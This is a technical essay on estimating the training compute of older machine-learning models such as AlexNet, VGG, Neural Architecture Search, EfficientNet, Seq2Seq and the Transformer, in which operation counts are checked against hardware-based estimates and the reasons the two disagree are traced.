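GoogLeNet is a Google image network from 2014 whose paper gives no number of epochs. There is no hardware check like the one for GPT-2, so the obvious approach is to look at other networks trained on the same ImageNet photographs. OpenAI used 74 epochs for VGG, which came out the same year, and 90 for AlexNet. ResNet-152 trained for up to 120. GoogLeNet's forward pass takes about 1.5 billion multiply-adds, so one epoch takes

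1.5 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 × 1.28 × 10^6 = 1.15 × 10^16 FLOP

and the whole run between 8.5 × 10^17 FLOP with VGG's epoch count and 1.4 × 10^18 with ResNet-152's. The range looks reassuringly narrow, but it only shows how much three other networks differ. GoogLeNet's developers could have trained for 50 epochs or for 250.

Hernandez and Brown's figures give a rough lower limit on how long GoogLeNet trained. They imply that a later version needed about eight epochs to match AlexNet's accuracy. The original was considerably more accurate than AlexNet by the end of training, so it must have trained for more than eight epochs, unless it learned much faster than the later version. Eight epochs would be a poor guess for the full run, though, because it would give 9 × 10^16 FLOP, around a tenth of the estimate based on the other networks.

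### Missing epochs in a large dataset

With hundreds of models, nobody can investigate each one as closely as GPT-2. Ho and colleagues collected about 400 language models from 226 papers to measure how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a given score. About 230 had all the information the analysis required, though even for these the number of epochs was often unknown.

In their main analysis, Ho and colleagues avoided the need to know the number of epochs by using the size of the dataset and ignoring repeats. They also tested the number of tokens processed, including repeats, and a measure that gave repeats less weight because a model learns less from text it has already processed several times. For each of these two measures, they either dropped the models with unknown epochs, which removed around 100, or assumed that those models had trained for one epoch.

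| Measure of training data | Unknown epochs | Months for methods to double in efficiency (median) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset size | not needed | 6.1 | 2.6 to 14.8 |
| Tokens processed | dropped | 3.0 | 0.9 to 22.0 |
| Tokens processed | set to 1 | 1.7 | −7.3 to 20.2 |
| Tokens processed, repeats count for less | dropped | 3.4 | 0.9 to 10.9 |
| Tokens processed, repeats count for less | set to 1 | 5.8 | 2.4 to 16.4 |

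The ranges overlap so much that the medians alone mean little. But in the third row, where unknown epochs are set to 1, the range includes negative values, which would mean that methods became less efficient. The analysis therefore no longer shows statistically significant progress. Ho and colleagues suspect that the assumption of one epoch caused this.

One epoch is a reasonable guess for many recent language models but a bad guess for older models. Komatsuzaki's list, which covers 2018 and 2019, has no known value below 10, and Ho and colleagues found papers that reported 100 to 1,000 epochs. If a model trained for 40 epochs, assuming one epoch makes the compute estimate too low by a factor of 40. Excluding models with no reported epoch count avoids that error, but the remaining sample may not be typical, because careful reporting may be more common in some years or at some institutions.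 A typical value for the year would probably be a better guess than one epoch, provided the analysis also accounts for how widely the real values vary.

### When a missing batch size matters

If a paper gives the length of training only in steps, estimating the compute also requires the batch size. He and colleagues reported that they trained ResNet-152 for 600,000 steps with a batch size of 256. If they had left out the batch size, guessing 128 would have halved the estimate and guessing 512 would have doubled it.

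If the paper gives the number of epochs, the batch size cancels out. With N examples in the dataset and a batch size of B, an epoch takes N/B steps of B examples each, so it processes N examples.

If a paper gives both steps and epochs, the batch size can be calculated. For ResNet-152, 153.6 million images divided by 600,000 steps gives 256 images per batch. In one of Komatsuzaki's experiments, 6,500 steps cover a dataset of 45 million tokens, so each batch holds about 6,900 tokens.

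Training speed multiplied by training time gives the amount of data processed, without needing the number of steps or the batch size. Thomas's log for one run shows 23,092 tokens per second over 282,366 seconds, which gives 6.52 billion tokens and matches the total in the log. Older papers sometimes include a speed in images or words per second as evidence of how fast their software is, so it is worth looking for one before guessing a batch size. The speed has to be for the whole system, and an average over the full run is better than a peak speed.

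### Augmentation and image size

Image networks usually train on altered copies of their photographs, a practice called augmentation. The code might cut out a random part of each photograph or flip it left to right. If it makes one altered copy of each photograph per epoch, augmentation doesn't change how much the network processes. An epoch of 1.28 million photographs still takes 1.28 million forward and backward passes.

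Data augmentation doesn't multiply training compute, though a paper's wording can suggest that it does. AlexNet's developers wrote that random crops and flips made their training set 2,048 times larger, but 2,048 is the number of different versions the code could produce from one photograph, not the number the network processed in each epoch. Multiplying by 2,048 would raise AlexNet's estimated compute from about 5 × 10^17 to 10^21 FLOP, more than the estimate for Xception's run on a far larger dataset.

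Augmentation adds compute if the network processes several versions of each image in every epoch. Some methods train a network to recognize that two altered copies show the same photograph, which takes two passes per photograph instead of one. Some teams instead make the copies in advance and store them. If the dataset size in the paper includes these copies, the estimator only has to multiply it by the number of epochs. If it includes only the original photographs, the estimator also has to multiply by the number of copies per photograph.

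Larger images also cost more. In Epoch AI's formula for a convolutional layer, the number of operations is proportional to the height times the width of the input. Going from 224 × 224 pixels to 299 × 299, two common sizes, therefore multiplies the work in the convolutions by

(299 / 224)² = 1.78

An estimator who takes the operation count from a table for 224-pixel images, when the model was trained on 299-pixel images, will underestimate the total by 44%. In Transformers that treat parts of an image as tokens, the operation count rises somewhat faster than the image's area, because the attention layers compare every token with the others.

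Some training schedules change the image size partway through, so the estimator has to calculate each stage separately. Suppose a convolutional network trains for 60 epochs at 128 pixels and 30 at 224. An epoch at the smaller size takes (128/224)² = 0.33 times as much compute, so the run is equivalent to 0.33 × 60 + 30, or about 50 epochs at 224 pixels. Using the 224-pixel operation count for all 90 epochs would overstate the total by about 80%.

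Image papers also describe how the network was tested, and those details don't belong in the training estimate. AlexNet's developers averaged the network's predictions over ten crops of each test photograph, which multiplied the compute used for testing by ten but didn't affect the compute used for training.

### Missing chips and number formats

The hardware method needs the chip's peak speed, which is a problem if the paper doesn't name the chip. Epoch AI sometimes infers the chip from the institution and the year, for example by assuming that Google used the TPUs of the time. This assumption can be wrong for older models. Google trained Xception on NVIDIA K80s in 2016, and Patterson and colleagues' figures for Google's Transformer (Big) include a run on NVIDIA P100s.

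If there are no such clues, Epoch AI's guide recommends using the average peak speed of the chips in that year's papers. The averages are in units of 10^12 FLOP/s:

| Year | 32-bit | 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1.58 | – |
| 2013 | 1.58 | – |
| 2014 | 3.35 | – |
| 2015 | 4.96 | 9.43 |
| 2016 | 6.83 | – |
| 2017 | 5.82 | 18.7 |
| 2018 | 9.37 | 110 |
| 2019 | 67.9 | 420 |
| 2020 | 58.1 | 420 |
| 2021 | 64.7 | 366 |

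These averages come from only 35 publications, or three or four per year. The values for 2012 and 2013 both equal the peak of the GTX 580, the card used to train AlexNet.

For the years up to 2016, the 32-bit averages are good enough for a rough estimate. OpenAI's worked examples include five systems from 2014 to 2016 with known chips, which can be used to check the averages. The average for the year is too low by 34% for VGG, 4% for the translation system Seq2Seq, 17% for Deep Speech 2 and 20% for Xception, and too high by 63% for Neural Architecture Search. Some of these papers may be among the 35, so the test may not be fully independent.

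From 2019 on, the averages are much too high for a single chip. NVIDIA's V100 has a 32-bit peak of 15.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s, less than a quarter of the 2019 average. The 16-bit average of 420 × 10^12 is more than three times the peak of a V100 or a TPU v3 chip. Some entries are most likely for devices with several chips, such as Google's four-chip TPU v3. For a 2019 paper that says only "8 GPUs", the V100's own peak is a better assumption than the average.

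Even when a paper names the chip, it may not give the number format. Epoch AI assumes 32-bit by default for anything trained before 2019, since earlier work rarely used 16-bit numbers. For large models that companies trained later, the guide suggests assuming the fastest format, because these companies had good reasons to use it and engineers who could. This second default is risky. For Image GPT, it led to an estimate 2.7 to 7 times as high as the operation count. The choice matters most around 2018 and 2019, when chips with fast 16-bit arithmetic were already common but much of the software still used 32-bit numbers. Epoch AI now uses a language model to classify number formats for its database. In a test on 192 models, 4% of the classifications were wrong.

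MedBERT, the medical language model that trained for a week on one V100, shows how much depends on the format when nothing else is in doubt. At 30% utilization, the three possible peaks give:

| Arithmetic | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 2.8 × 10^18 |
| 16-bit without tensor cores | 5.6 × 10^18 |
| 16-bit with tensor cores | 2.3 × 10^19 |

Epoch AI puts the uncertainty at a factor of four, which is the ratio between the last two rows of the table. Including 32-bit arithmetic, the default for small groups, raises it to a factor of eight. An estimator who can't decide could use 8 × 10^18, which is within a factor of three of every value in the table.

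The format doesn't affect how many operations MedBERT's training required. It creates uncertainty only in the hardware method, which infers the operations from the chip's speed. If the paper or the code gives the number of steps, the batch size and the sequence length, counting the operations directly avoids this uncertainty.

Nearly all older papers also leave out utilization. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) used a dataset of 124 image models, and most of the models' papers did not state the total compute. Erdil and Besiroglu mainly counted operations. When they used the hardware method and couldn't work out the utilization, they often assumed 30%. That is a reasonable middle value, but using it for every model hides any real change in utilization over time.

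### When only limits are left

When even the architecture and hardware are unknown, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from a model's test scores. It fits a curve to the scores of models with known compute, then reads off how much compute would produce the score in question. This works best among models with similarly efficient methods, so a curve fitted to recent language models would be misleading for one from 2017. Because these estimates already assume a relationship between scores and compute, Epoch AI advises leaving them out of studies of that relationship.

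An upper limit is often easier to defend than an estimate. For several influential papers that used little compute, OpenAI made conservative assumptions about the missing details and reported only a maximum. Word2Vec, a 2013 method for representing words as lists of numbers, took less than 0.00045 petaflop/s-days, or about 4 × 10^16 FLOP. This limit is enough to show that training took little compute, but plotting it as an estimate will place the model too high.

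When an unknown value has a lower and an upper limit, the usual estimate is the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the limits. For limits of 10 and 100, this is about 32, which is at most 3.2 times too high or too low. The ordinary average, 55, could be 5.5 times too high.

### Google's translation system

OpenAI used such a compromise in the boldest estimate in *AI and Compute*, for Google's Neural Machine Translation system (GNMT) of 2016. The calculation starts from a research model that trained on 96 K80 GPUs for nine days:

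96 × 9 × 86,400 × 8.5 × 10^12 × 0.33 = 2.1 × 10^20 FLOP

As with Xception, this estimate would be half as large if the 96 GPUs were processors on 48 boards. OpenAI wanted a figure for the production model, which translated text for Google's users. That model trained on 100 to 1,000 times as much data as the research model, but for one epoch instead of ten, so it processed 10 to 100 times as much text. OpenAI multiplied the research model's compute by the geometric mean, √(10 × 100), or about 32. The result is 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP, close to the printed figure of 6.9 × 10^21 FLOP (79 petaflop/s-days).

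The limits give a range of 2 × 10^21 to 2 × 10^22. Multiplying by the amount of text also assumes that the production model was the same size as the research model and was trained on all the data once. If either assumption is wrong, the true figure could be outside this range.

The factor of 32 changes GNMT's place on the 2018 list. It raises the estimate of the system's training compute from 2.4 petaflop/s-days, about half of Xception's, to more than three times that of Neural Architecture Search, which trained 12,800 networks.

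*AI and efficiency*, OpenAI's 2020 list of efficiency gains, puts GNMT at 1,620 teraflop/s-days, or 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, about one-fiftieth of the 2018 estimate. It credits the figure to Google's paper on the Transformer. The factor of 32 accounts for most of the difference. The remaining factor of 1.5 would fit six days of training instead of nine, or a utilization of 22% instead of 33%.

The 2018 and 2020 figures for GNMT's training compute don't necessarily contradict each other, because they are for different models. The 2020 list compares systems by their score on a public English–French translation test, so the relevant compute is that of the research model that achieved the score. On that basis, the Transformer matched GNMT with a ninth of the compute. Using the 2018 figure for the production model would make the gain about 440-fold, but almost all of that would come from comparing one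 model's test score with another model's compute.

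## Image models on which the two routes can be compared

OpenAI published both an operation count and a hardware estimate for three image models. If the count is right, dividing it by the number of operations the chips could have done at full speed gives the run's utilization.

| Model | Operation count (FLOP) | Printed hardware estimate | Listed chips and days at full speed | Implied utilization |
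|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 4.7 × 10^17 | 5.0 × 10^17 | 1.5 × 10^18 | 31% |
| VGG | 8.5 × 10^18 | 1.0 × 10^19 | 2.6 × 10^19 | 32% |
| Neural Architecture Search | 1.9 × 10^21 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 8.1 × 10^21 | 24% |

Epoch AI made the same comparison for a few models and found that estimates from the two routes never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. This agreement is encouraging, though some of it comes from the choice of inputs.

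### AlexNet

Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet for roughly 90 epochs on 1.2 million images, which took five to six days on two GTX 580 GPUs. With the 0.724 billion multiply-adds from the layer count, the first route gives

0.724 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 × 90 × 1.2 × 10^6 = 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP

and the second gives

2 × 5.5 × 86,400 × 1.58 × 10^12 × 0.33 = 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP

The two estimates differ by only 6%, but that depends heavily on the assumed utilization of 33%. The count implies a utilization of 34% if the run took five days and 29% if it took six, so OpenAI's usual assumption happened to be almost exactly right. With the 40% that Epoch AI suggests for image networks, the hardware estimate would have been 6.0 × 10^17, or 28% above the count. Hobbhahn's range of 30–75% for single GPUs would have given between 4.5 × 10^17 and 1.1 × 10^18.

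The assumption may not be fully independent of AlexNet either. OpenAI based it on experience, and Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three authors, later co-wrote the addendum to OpenAI's analysis.

The comparison is useful for catching large errors. Multiplying the count by 2,048 to include the altered copies of each photograph would mean the GPUs ran at 640 times their peak speed. The comparison can easily miss smaller errors. For example, ignoring the split between the two GPUs raises the implied utilization to 49%, which is high for 2012 but not impossible.

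A rate near 31% is plausible for this run because Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote their own optimized GPU code, and the GPUs exchanged data only at certain layers. The CPU also prepared each batch of images while the GPUs trained on the previous one, so the GPUs did not have to wait for data.

Both estimates cover a single network, which had an error rate of 18.2% in the 2012 ImageNet contest. The winning entry, with an error rate of 15.3%, averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which were pretrained on 15 million images. Pairing the 15.3% with 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP understates the compute behind that result by a factor of more than five.

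### VGG

VGG is a family of networks with 11 to 19 layers, which Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, used to test whether greater depth improves accuracy. OpenAI's count uses 16 billion multiply-adds per image but doesn't specify the depth. The layer sizes in the paper settle the question. Training took 370,000 steps with a batch size of 256, or 94.7 million images, which gives these totals:

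| Layers | Multiply-adds per image (billions) | Training compute (FLOP) | Days on four GPUs at 33% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 7.6 | 4.3 × 10^18 | 7.4 |
| 13 | 11.3 | 6.4 × 10^18 | 11.0 |
| 16, some with 1 × 1 filters | 11.8 | 6.7 × 10^18 | 11.5 |
| 16, all with 3 × 3 filters | 15.5 | 8.8 × 10^18 | 15.1 |
| 19 | 19.6 | 1.1 × 10^19 | 19.2 |

OpenAI's figure of 8.5 × 10^18 fits the 16-layer network with 3 × 3 filters throughout. It is slightly below the table's total because it uses 1.2 million images per epoch instead of 1.28 million. The total for the 19-layer network would be about 30% higher.

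The hardware estimate has an arithmetic problem. OpenAI lists four Titan Black GPUs, 15 days, a peak of 5.1 × 10^12 FLOP/s and 33% utilization:

4 × 15 × 86,400 × 5.1 × 10^12 × 0.33 = 8.7 × 10^18 FLOP

The printed total is 1.0 × 10^19. Simonyan and Zisserman reported that a network took two to three weeks to train, and the midpoint, 17.5 days, gives 1.02 × 10^19. OpenAI probably used 17.5 days in its calculation but listed 15. The total calculated from the listed inputs is within about 2% of the operation count, while the printed total is about 20% above it. Neither gap matters much, because the reported range of training times allows totals from 8.1 × 10^18 (14 days) to 1.2 × 10^19 (21 days).

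The training time depended on the network, so the 19-layer version presumably took the full three weeks, which implies 30% utilization. At the same rate, the larger 16-layer network would have taken about 17 days and the 13-layer network about 12, which fits the reported range reasonably well. Only the 11-layer network, at 8 days, falls far outside it. Dividing each batch among four GPUs made training 3.75 times as fast as on one, so communication between the GPUs explains little of the shortfall from full utilization.

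Neither route includes the training that came before the final run. Simonyan and Zisserman found it hard to train the deep networks from random weights, so they trained the 11-layer network first and copied seven of its layers into each deeper one. If the 11-layer network trained for all 370,000 steps, including that run raises the total for the larger 16-layer network from 8.8 × 10^18 to 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP.

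The most accurate versions had two more training stages. After training a network on photographs whose shorter side was 256 pixels, Simonyan and Zisserman continued from its weights with photographs at 384 pixels, then with a mixture of sizes. The network always received a 224 × 224 crop, so the operations per image stayed the same. If every stage had run for 370,000 steps, the 16-layer network would have taken 3.1 × 10^19 FLOP, 3.5 times the usual figure. That is probably too high, because the later stages started from trained weights to save time.

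Epoch AI's rule includes pretraining in the total, so the compute used to train at least the 11-layer network should be added. The close match between the two routes does not show that this compute is missing, because the "two to three weeks" probably describes only one stage, as does the operation count.

### Neural Architecture Search

The gap is larger for Neural Architecture Search, and looking into it makes it larger still. In Zoph and Le (2016), *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, a small network called the controller proposes designs for image networks. Each proposed network trains for 50 epochs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and its accuracy helps the controller choose the next designs. OpenAI counted

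10 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 × 50 × 50,000 × 12,800 = 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP

for 12,800 networks trained on 50,000 images each. One correction is easy. Zoph and Le set aside 5,000 of the images to measure accuracy, which leaves 45,000 for training and lowers the count to 1.7 × 10^21.

The figure of 10 billion multiply-adds per image is harder to defend. The best network from the search that excluded strides and pooling had 15 layers and 4.2 million parameters. It kept the full 32 × 32 grid throughout and used nearly every weight at all 1,024 positions, so it needed about 4.3 billion multiply-adds per image. The depth limit rose from 6 to 20 layers over the 12,800 networks and averaged 13, so this network was not unusually shallow.

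The design rules also limit how high the average could have been. A layer could have at most 64 filters, each no larger than 7 × 7, though it could take input from every earlier layer. If every network had used the largest filters and all possible connections, the average would have been about 18 billion multiply-adds. With randomly chosen filters and half of the connections, it would have been only about 1.3 billion. An average of 10 billion is therefore possible but improbable.

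The hardware estimate rests on 800 NVIDIA K40 GPUs running for 28 days:

800 × 28 × 86,400 × 4.2 × 10^12 × 0.33 = 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP

This matches one of OpenAI's two printed totals, 31 petaflop/s-days, and is slightly below the other, 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP. The duration comes from a footnote in Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017), *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, which gives the product of 800 GPUs and 28 days as "22,400 GPU-hours" when the unit should be GPU-days. An estimator who copied the printed unit would get 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP, too low by a factor of 24. Checking against the operation count would reveal the error, since even with the smaller networks the GPUs would have had to run at more than twice their peak speed.

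| Assumption | Operation count (FLOP) | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's inputs | 1.9 × 10^21 | 24% |
| 45,000 training images | 1.7 × 10^21 | 21% |
| 45,000 images and 4.3 billion multiply-adds | 7.4 × 10^20 | 9% |
| Three searches of that size | 2.2 × 10^21 | 27% |

Idle GPUs could partly explain a utilization rate as low as 9%. The search ran 100 copies of the controller, each of which sent out eight networks at a time and updated only after all eight had finished. Every network trained for the same number of epochs, so if a group had one large network and seven small ones, seven GPUs sat idle until the large one finished. If the slowest network in a group typically took twice as long as the average, half of the GPU time was wasted, and a utilization of 33% during training would fall to 17% overall. Zoph and colleagues used a shared queue of networks for their later search,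 which should avoid most of this idle time.

The 28 days may also cover more than one search. Zoph and Le ran separate CIFAR-10 searches with fixed strides, strides chosen by the controller, and pooling layers. If the 28 days covered a single search of 12,800 networks on 800 GPUs, each GPU trained 16 networks, at an average of 42 hours each. Three searches of that size would lower the average to 14 hours, which fits better with Zoph and Le's only description of the training time, that it "can take hours".

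The evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. A range of 7 × 10^20 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP for one search reflects the uncertainty better than either of OpenAI's figures. The apparent agreement within a factor of 1.5 came from combining a network size that was probably too large with a utilization that was probably too high.

### Networks that need few operations but run slowly

MobileNet and EfficientNet are image networks designed to need few operations. Most of the saving comes from splitting an ordinary convolution, in which each filter covers all the input channels, into two steps. A depthwise convolution first applies each filter to only one channel, and a layer of 1 × 1 filters then combines the channels. For 256 channels in and out, an ordinary 3 × 3 layer needs 9 × 256 × 256 = 589,824 multiply-adds per position. The two-step version needs 9 × 256 + 256 × 256 = 67,840, almost nine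 times fewer.

The depthwise layer needs less arithmetic, but the chip does that arithmetic more slowly. The layer uses each input value in up to nine multiply-adds, compared with up to 9 × 256 = 2,304 in the ordinary layer, so the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory.

Hobbhahn suspected that a profiler error caused his utilization of about 0.04 for both networks. Timings from other researchers can be used to test this explanation. In *Revisiting ResNets*, Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021) compared EfficientNets with ResNet-RS, an updated version of the older ResNet design. With an initial training batch of 128 images, EfficientNet-B0 took 0.47 seconds on a V100 and ResNet-RS-50 took 0.31, even though ResNet-RS-50 needs almost six times as many operations. ResNet-RS-50 therefore did 8.7 times as many operations per second as EfficientNet-B0. On a TPU v3, it did 7.4 times as many.

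These timings also give the estimate that the hardware route would have produced for a full training run. The table assumes 350 epochs of ImageNet, the schedule Bello and colleagues used, and treats each time as one training step on 128 images in 32-bit arithmetic.

| | EfficientNet-B0 | ResNet-RS-50 |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per image, forward pass | 0.8 × 10^9 | 4.6 × 10^9 |
| Operation count for the run | 1.1 × 10^18 | 6.2 × 10^18 |
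| V100-days | 19.0 | 12.6 |
| Actual utilization | 4% | 36% |
| Hardware estimate at 33% | 8.5 × 10^18 | 5.6 × 10^18 |

The hardware estimate is 9% too low for ResNet-RS-50 and about eight times too high for EfficientNet-B0, which puts the two networks in the wrong order. Using the V100's tensor-core peak, as Epoch AI's default for large companies suggests, would multiply both estimates by eight.

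Less extreme designs show a smaller version of the same effect. ResNeXt is a variant of ResNet whose filters each cover only a group of channels, like the filters in AlexNet's split layers. *Designing Network Design Spaces* (2020), which introduced the RegNet family of image networks, gives the time to train both types for 100 epochs on eight GPUs:

| Network | Multiply-adds (billions) | Convolution outputs per image (millions) | Hours | Utilization if V100s in 32-bit |
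|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4.1 | 11.1 | 12.2 | 57% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 4.2 | 14.4 | 18.0 | 40% |
| ResNet-152 | 11.5 | 22.6 | 29.2 | 67% |
| ResNeXt-152 | 11.7 | 29.7 | 45.7 | 43% |

The ResNeXt networks took about 50% longer with nearly the same number of operations. They also produced about 30% more output values, which the chip has to write to memory and read again. The last column depends on the chip and number format, but the difference between the two types of network does not. In the RegNet experiments, the number of output values could track running time on a V100 more closely than the operation count did. The RegNet paper also reports that one of its models runs five times as fast as EfficientNet-B5, which has a similar operation count.

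Given this evidence, low utilization explains the gap better than a counting error does. The operation counts for these networks were calculated from their layers and the times were measured directly, so a faulty profiler can't have produced the gap. Hobbhahn's utilization figure of 4% could be 8% if his runs used 32-bit numbers, but assuming 33% would still overstate the compute fourfold.

The mismatch also changes the meaning of the 44-fold gain from AlexNet to EfficientNet-B0. Hernandez and Brown measured operations because arithmetic speed, rather than memory or communication, usually limited their research. They noted that 44 might be too low because it left out gains such as better GPU utilization. But utilization probably fell between these two networks. If AlexNet reaches 33% of a chip's peak and EfficientNet-B0 reaches 4%, a 44-fold reduction in operations cuts time on the same chip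 by only about a factor of five.

### Choosing a route for an image model

For networks built from ordinary convolutions, such as AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, the paper usually gives the layer sizes, so the operation count should be the main estimate. The hardware route is a useful check, but only a gap of more than about a factor of two is a good reason to look for a mistake, because a smaller gap may just reflect utilization. If the ResNets in the RegNet paper did train on V100s in 32-bit precision, assuming 33% utilization would underestimate their compute by a factor of 1.7 to 2.

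Operation counting is the only safe choice for networks with depthwise convolutions. When a paper describes such a network too loosely for its operations to be counted, a hardware estimate that assumes 33% utilization is better treated as an upper limit. OpenAI's estimate of 4.5 × 10^20 FLOP for Xception, which consists largely of depthwise convolutions followed by 1 × 1 filters, comes from the hardware route alone, so the true figure may well be several times lower.

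Neither route works well for searches over many network designs. Counting operations requires the average size of thousands of unpublished networks, and chip-days include the time GPUs spent waiting. A log of the networks tried would solve the problem. Without one, an estimator can at best calculate both figures and report the range between them.

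## Language and translation models on which the estimates disagree

OpenAI's paired estimates for image models differ by at most a factor of 1.5. Published estimates for three well-known language systems differ by larger factors: 5.5 for Seq2Seq, 3.3 for the Transformer and 2.8 for BERT-Large. All three papers give enough detail to calculate the training compute again. For Seq2Seq and BERT-Large, the most literal calculation gives a lower figure than all of those published estimates.

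### Seq2Seq

*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) describes Seq2Seq, a Google system that translates English into French using two LSTMs with four layers each. The first, the encoder, reads the English sentence one word at a time and turns it into a list of 8,000 numbers. The second, the decoder, generates the French sentence from those numbers, scoring all 80,000 words of its vocabulary at every position.

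OpenAI estimated the training compute by both routes. The operation count lists these factors:

(348 + 304) × 10^6 words × 0.380 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 × 7.5 epochs = 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP

The printed total is only 7.3 × 10^18. Using 5 epochs instead of 7.5 would give 7.4 × 10^18, so whoever did the calculation probably used 5. That number also appears in the paper's learning rate schedule, which held the rate constant for five epochs and then halved it every half epoch until training stopped at 7.5.

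The training speed shows that 7.5 epochs is right. Eight GPUs together processed 6,300 words per second, counting both languages. At that speed, 7.5 epochs of 652 million words take 9.0 days and five epochs take 6.0. Sutskever and colleagues report that training took about ten days.

The figure of 0.380 billion multiply-adds per word contains a larger error. The network has 384 million parameters, and OpenAI seems to have rounded that number and used it as the operation count. But most of the parameters are in embedding tables, which need no arithmetic, and each word passes through only one of the two LSTMs.

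| Part | Parameters (millions) | Multiply-adds per English word (millions) | Multiply-adds per French word (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English embedding table | 160 | 0 | – |
| French embedding table | 80 | – | 0 |
| Encoder | 32 | 32 | – |
| Decoder | 32 | – | 32 |
| Output matrix | 80 | – | 80 |
| Total | 384 | 32 | 112 |

One epoch has 304 million English words and 348 million French ones, which makes 4.87 × 10^16 multiply-adds, or about 75 million per word. That is a fifth of OpenAI's figure. The whole run comes to

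4.87 × 10^16 × 2 × 3 × 7.5 = 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP

The output matrix accounts for 57% of this, so counting only the LSTMs would miss more than half of the compute.

Another speed in the paper confirms that 0.380 billion is too high. Before the team spread the network over eight GPUs, a single GPU processed about 1,700 words per second. At 0.380 billion multiply-adds per word, that GPU would have performed

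1,700 × 0.380 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 = 3.9 × 10^12 FLOP/s

OpenAI lists the GPU as an NVIDIA K20, which has a peak of 3.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, so it would have run at 111% of its peak. Even the faster K40, with a peak of 4.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, would have had to reach 92%. At 75 million multiply-adds per word, the K20's utilization would have been a plausible 22%.

OpenAI's hardware estimate is

8 × 10 × 86,400 × 3.5 × 10^12 × 0.33 = 8.0 × 10^18 FLOP

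or 8.1 × 10^18 in print, which fits a utilization of exactly one third. The new count implies a utilization of only 9%. Eight GPUs were just 3.7 times as fast as one, which explains much of the shortfall. Each of the four LSTM layers ran on its own GPU, and the other four GPUs shared the output matrix. Those four had no work to do on the English words, and the LSTM layers had to wait for each other's results.

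OpenAI's two compute totals agree to within about 10%, but only by coincidence, because both are too high, one by a factor of 3.3 and the other by 3.7. The operation count used the wrong number of operations per word, and the hardware estimate assumed a higher utilization than the eight GPUs reached.

Hernandez and Brown used a third figure, 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP, as the starting point for their estimate that the Transformer was 61 times as efficient as Seq2Seq. They credit the figure to *AI and Compute*, but it does not appear there. OpenAI's hardware estimate is 0.093 petaflop/s-days, and five times that is 0.465 petaflop/s-days, or 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP. This matches the 465 teraflop/s-days on OpenAI's 2020 web page on efficiency.

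The number of networks behind the paper's best result is also five. Sutskever and colleagues trained them as copies of the same model with different starting weights and different orders of the data, then combined their predictions. Together they scored 34.8 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality that runs from 0 to 100, while a single network scored 30.6. So the 4.0 × 10^19 figure is almost certainly the compute for the ensemble, although Hernandez and Brown don't mention one. It is the right figure only if the comparison uses the ensemble's score rather than a single network's.

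The new count gives 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP for the five networks. OpenAI's listed factors multiply to the same figure for only one network, because its operations per word are about five times too high. The matching totals are therefore a coincidence and do not confirm the estimate.

### The Transformer

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the Transformer as a translation system with an encoder and a decoder. They trained their larger version, the "big" model, for 3.5 days on eight NVIDIA P100s and are among the few research teams of the period to have published a total:

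8 × 3.5 × 86,400 × 9.5 × 10^12 = 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP

"Attention Is All You Need" describes 9.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s as an estimate of the speed each P100 GPU could sustain in 32-bit arithmetic. But that is half of the 19 × 10^12 FLOP/s that Patterson and colleagues list as the P100's 16-bit peak, so it is essentially the chip's full 32-bit speed, and the calculation makes no real allowance for utilization.

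Vaswani and colleagues used a speed of 2.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s for a K80, which is a third of the peak that OpenAI uses. Their total for GNMT may therefore already include a realistic utilization, depending on whether "K80" means a board or one of its two processors.

"Attention Is All You Need" estimates that training the big Transformer took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP. OpenAI's estimate is a third of that, at 0.089 petaflop/s-days, or 7.7 × 10^18 FLOP. OpenAI doesn't show its calculation, but it probably used the same number of GPUs and training days and assumed its usual 33% utilization.

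The paper also gives all the information needed to count operations. The big model has six encoder layers and six decoder layers, each 1,024 numbers wide. Each decoder layer has an extra attention step, which compares the translation so far with the source sentence. Part of that step's computation runs on the source tokens.

| Part | Weights (millions) | Tokens that use them |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder layers | 75.5 | source |
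| Decoder's keys and values for the source sentence | 12.6 | source |
| Rest of the decoder layers | 88.1 | target |
| Vocabulary matrix | 37.9 | target |
| Total | 214.1 | |

The total is close to the 213 million parameters in the paper, which gives the vocabulary size only as "about 37000 tokens". The model uses a single vocabulary matrix to look up source and target tokens and to score possible next tokens, but only the scoring takes arithmetic.

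Each batch held about 25,000 source tokens and 25,000 target tokens. For an encoder-decoder model, the full six operations per parameter apply only if the token count covers one side:

6 × 213 × 10^6 × 25,000 × 300,000 steps = 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP

Comparisons between tokens in the attention layers add less than 1%, because the sentences are short.

Counting all 50,000 tokens in each batch would give 1.9 × 10^19 FLOP, but this wrongly assumes that every token passes through both the encoder and the decoder. The result is fairly close to Vaswani and colleagues' own figure, but because of that error it does not confirm it.

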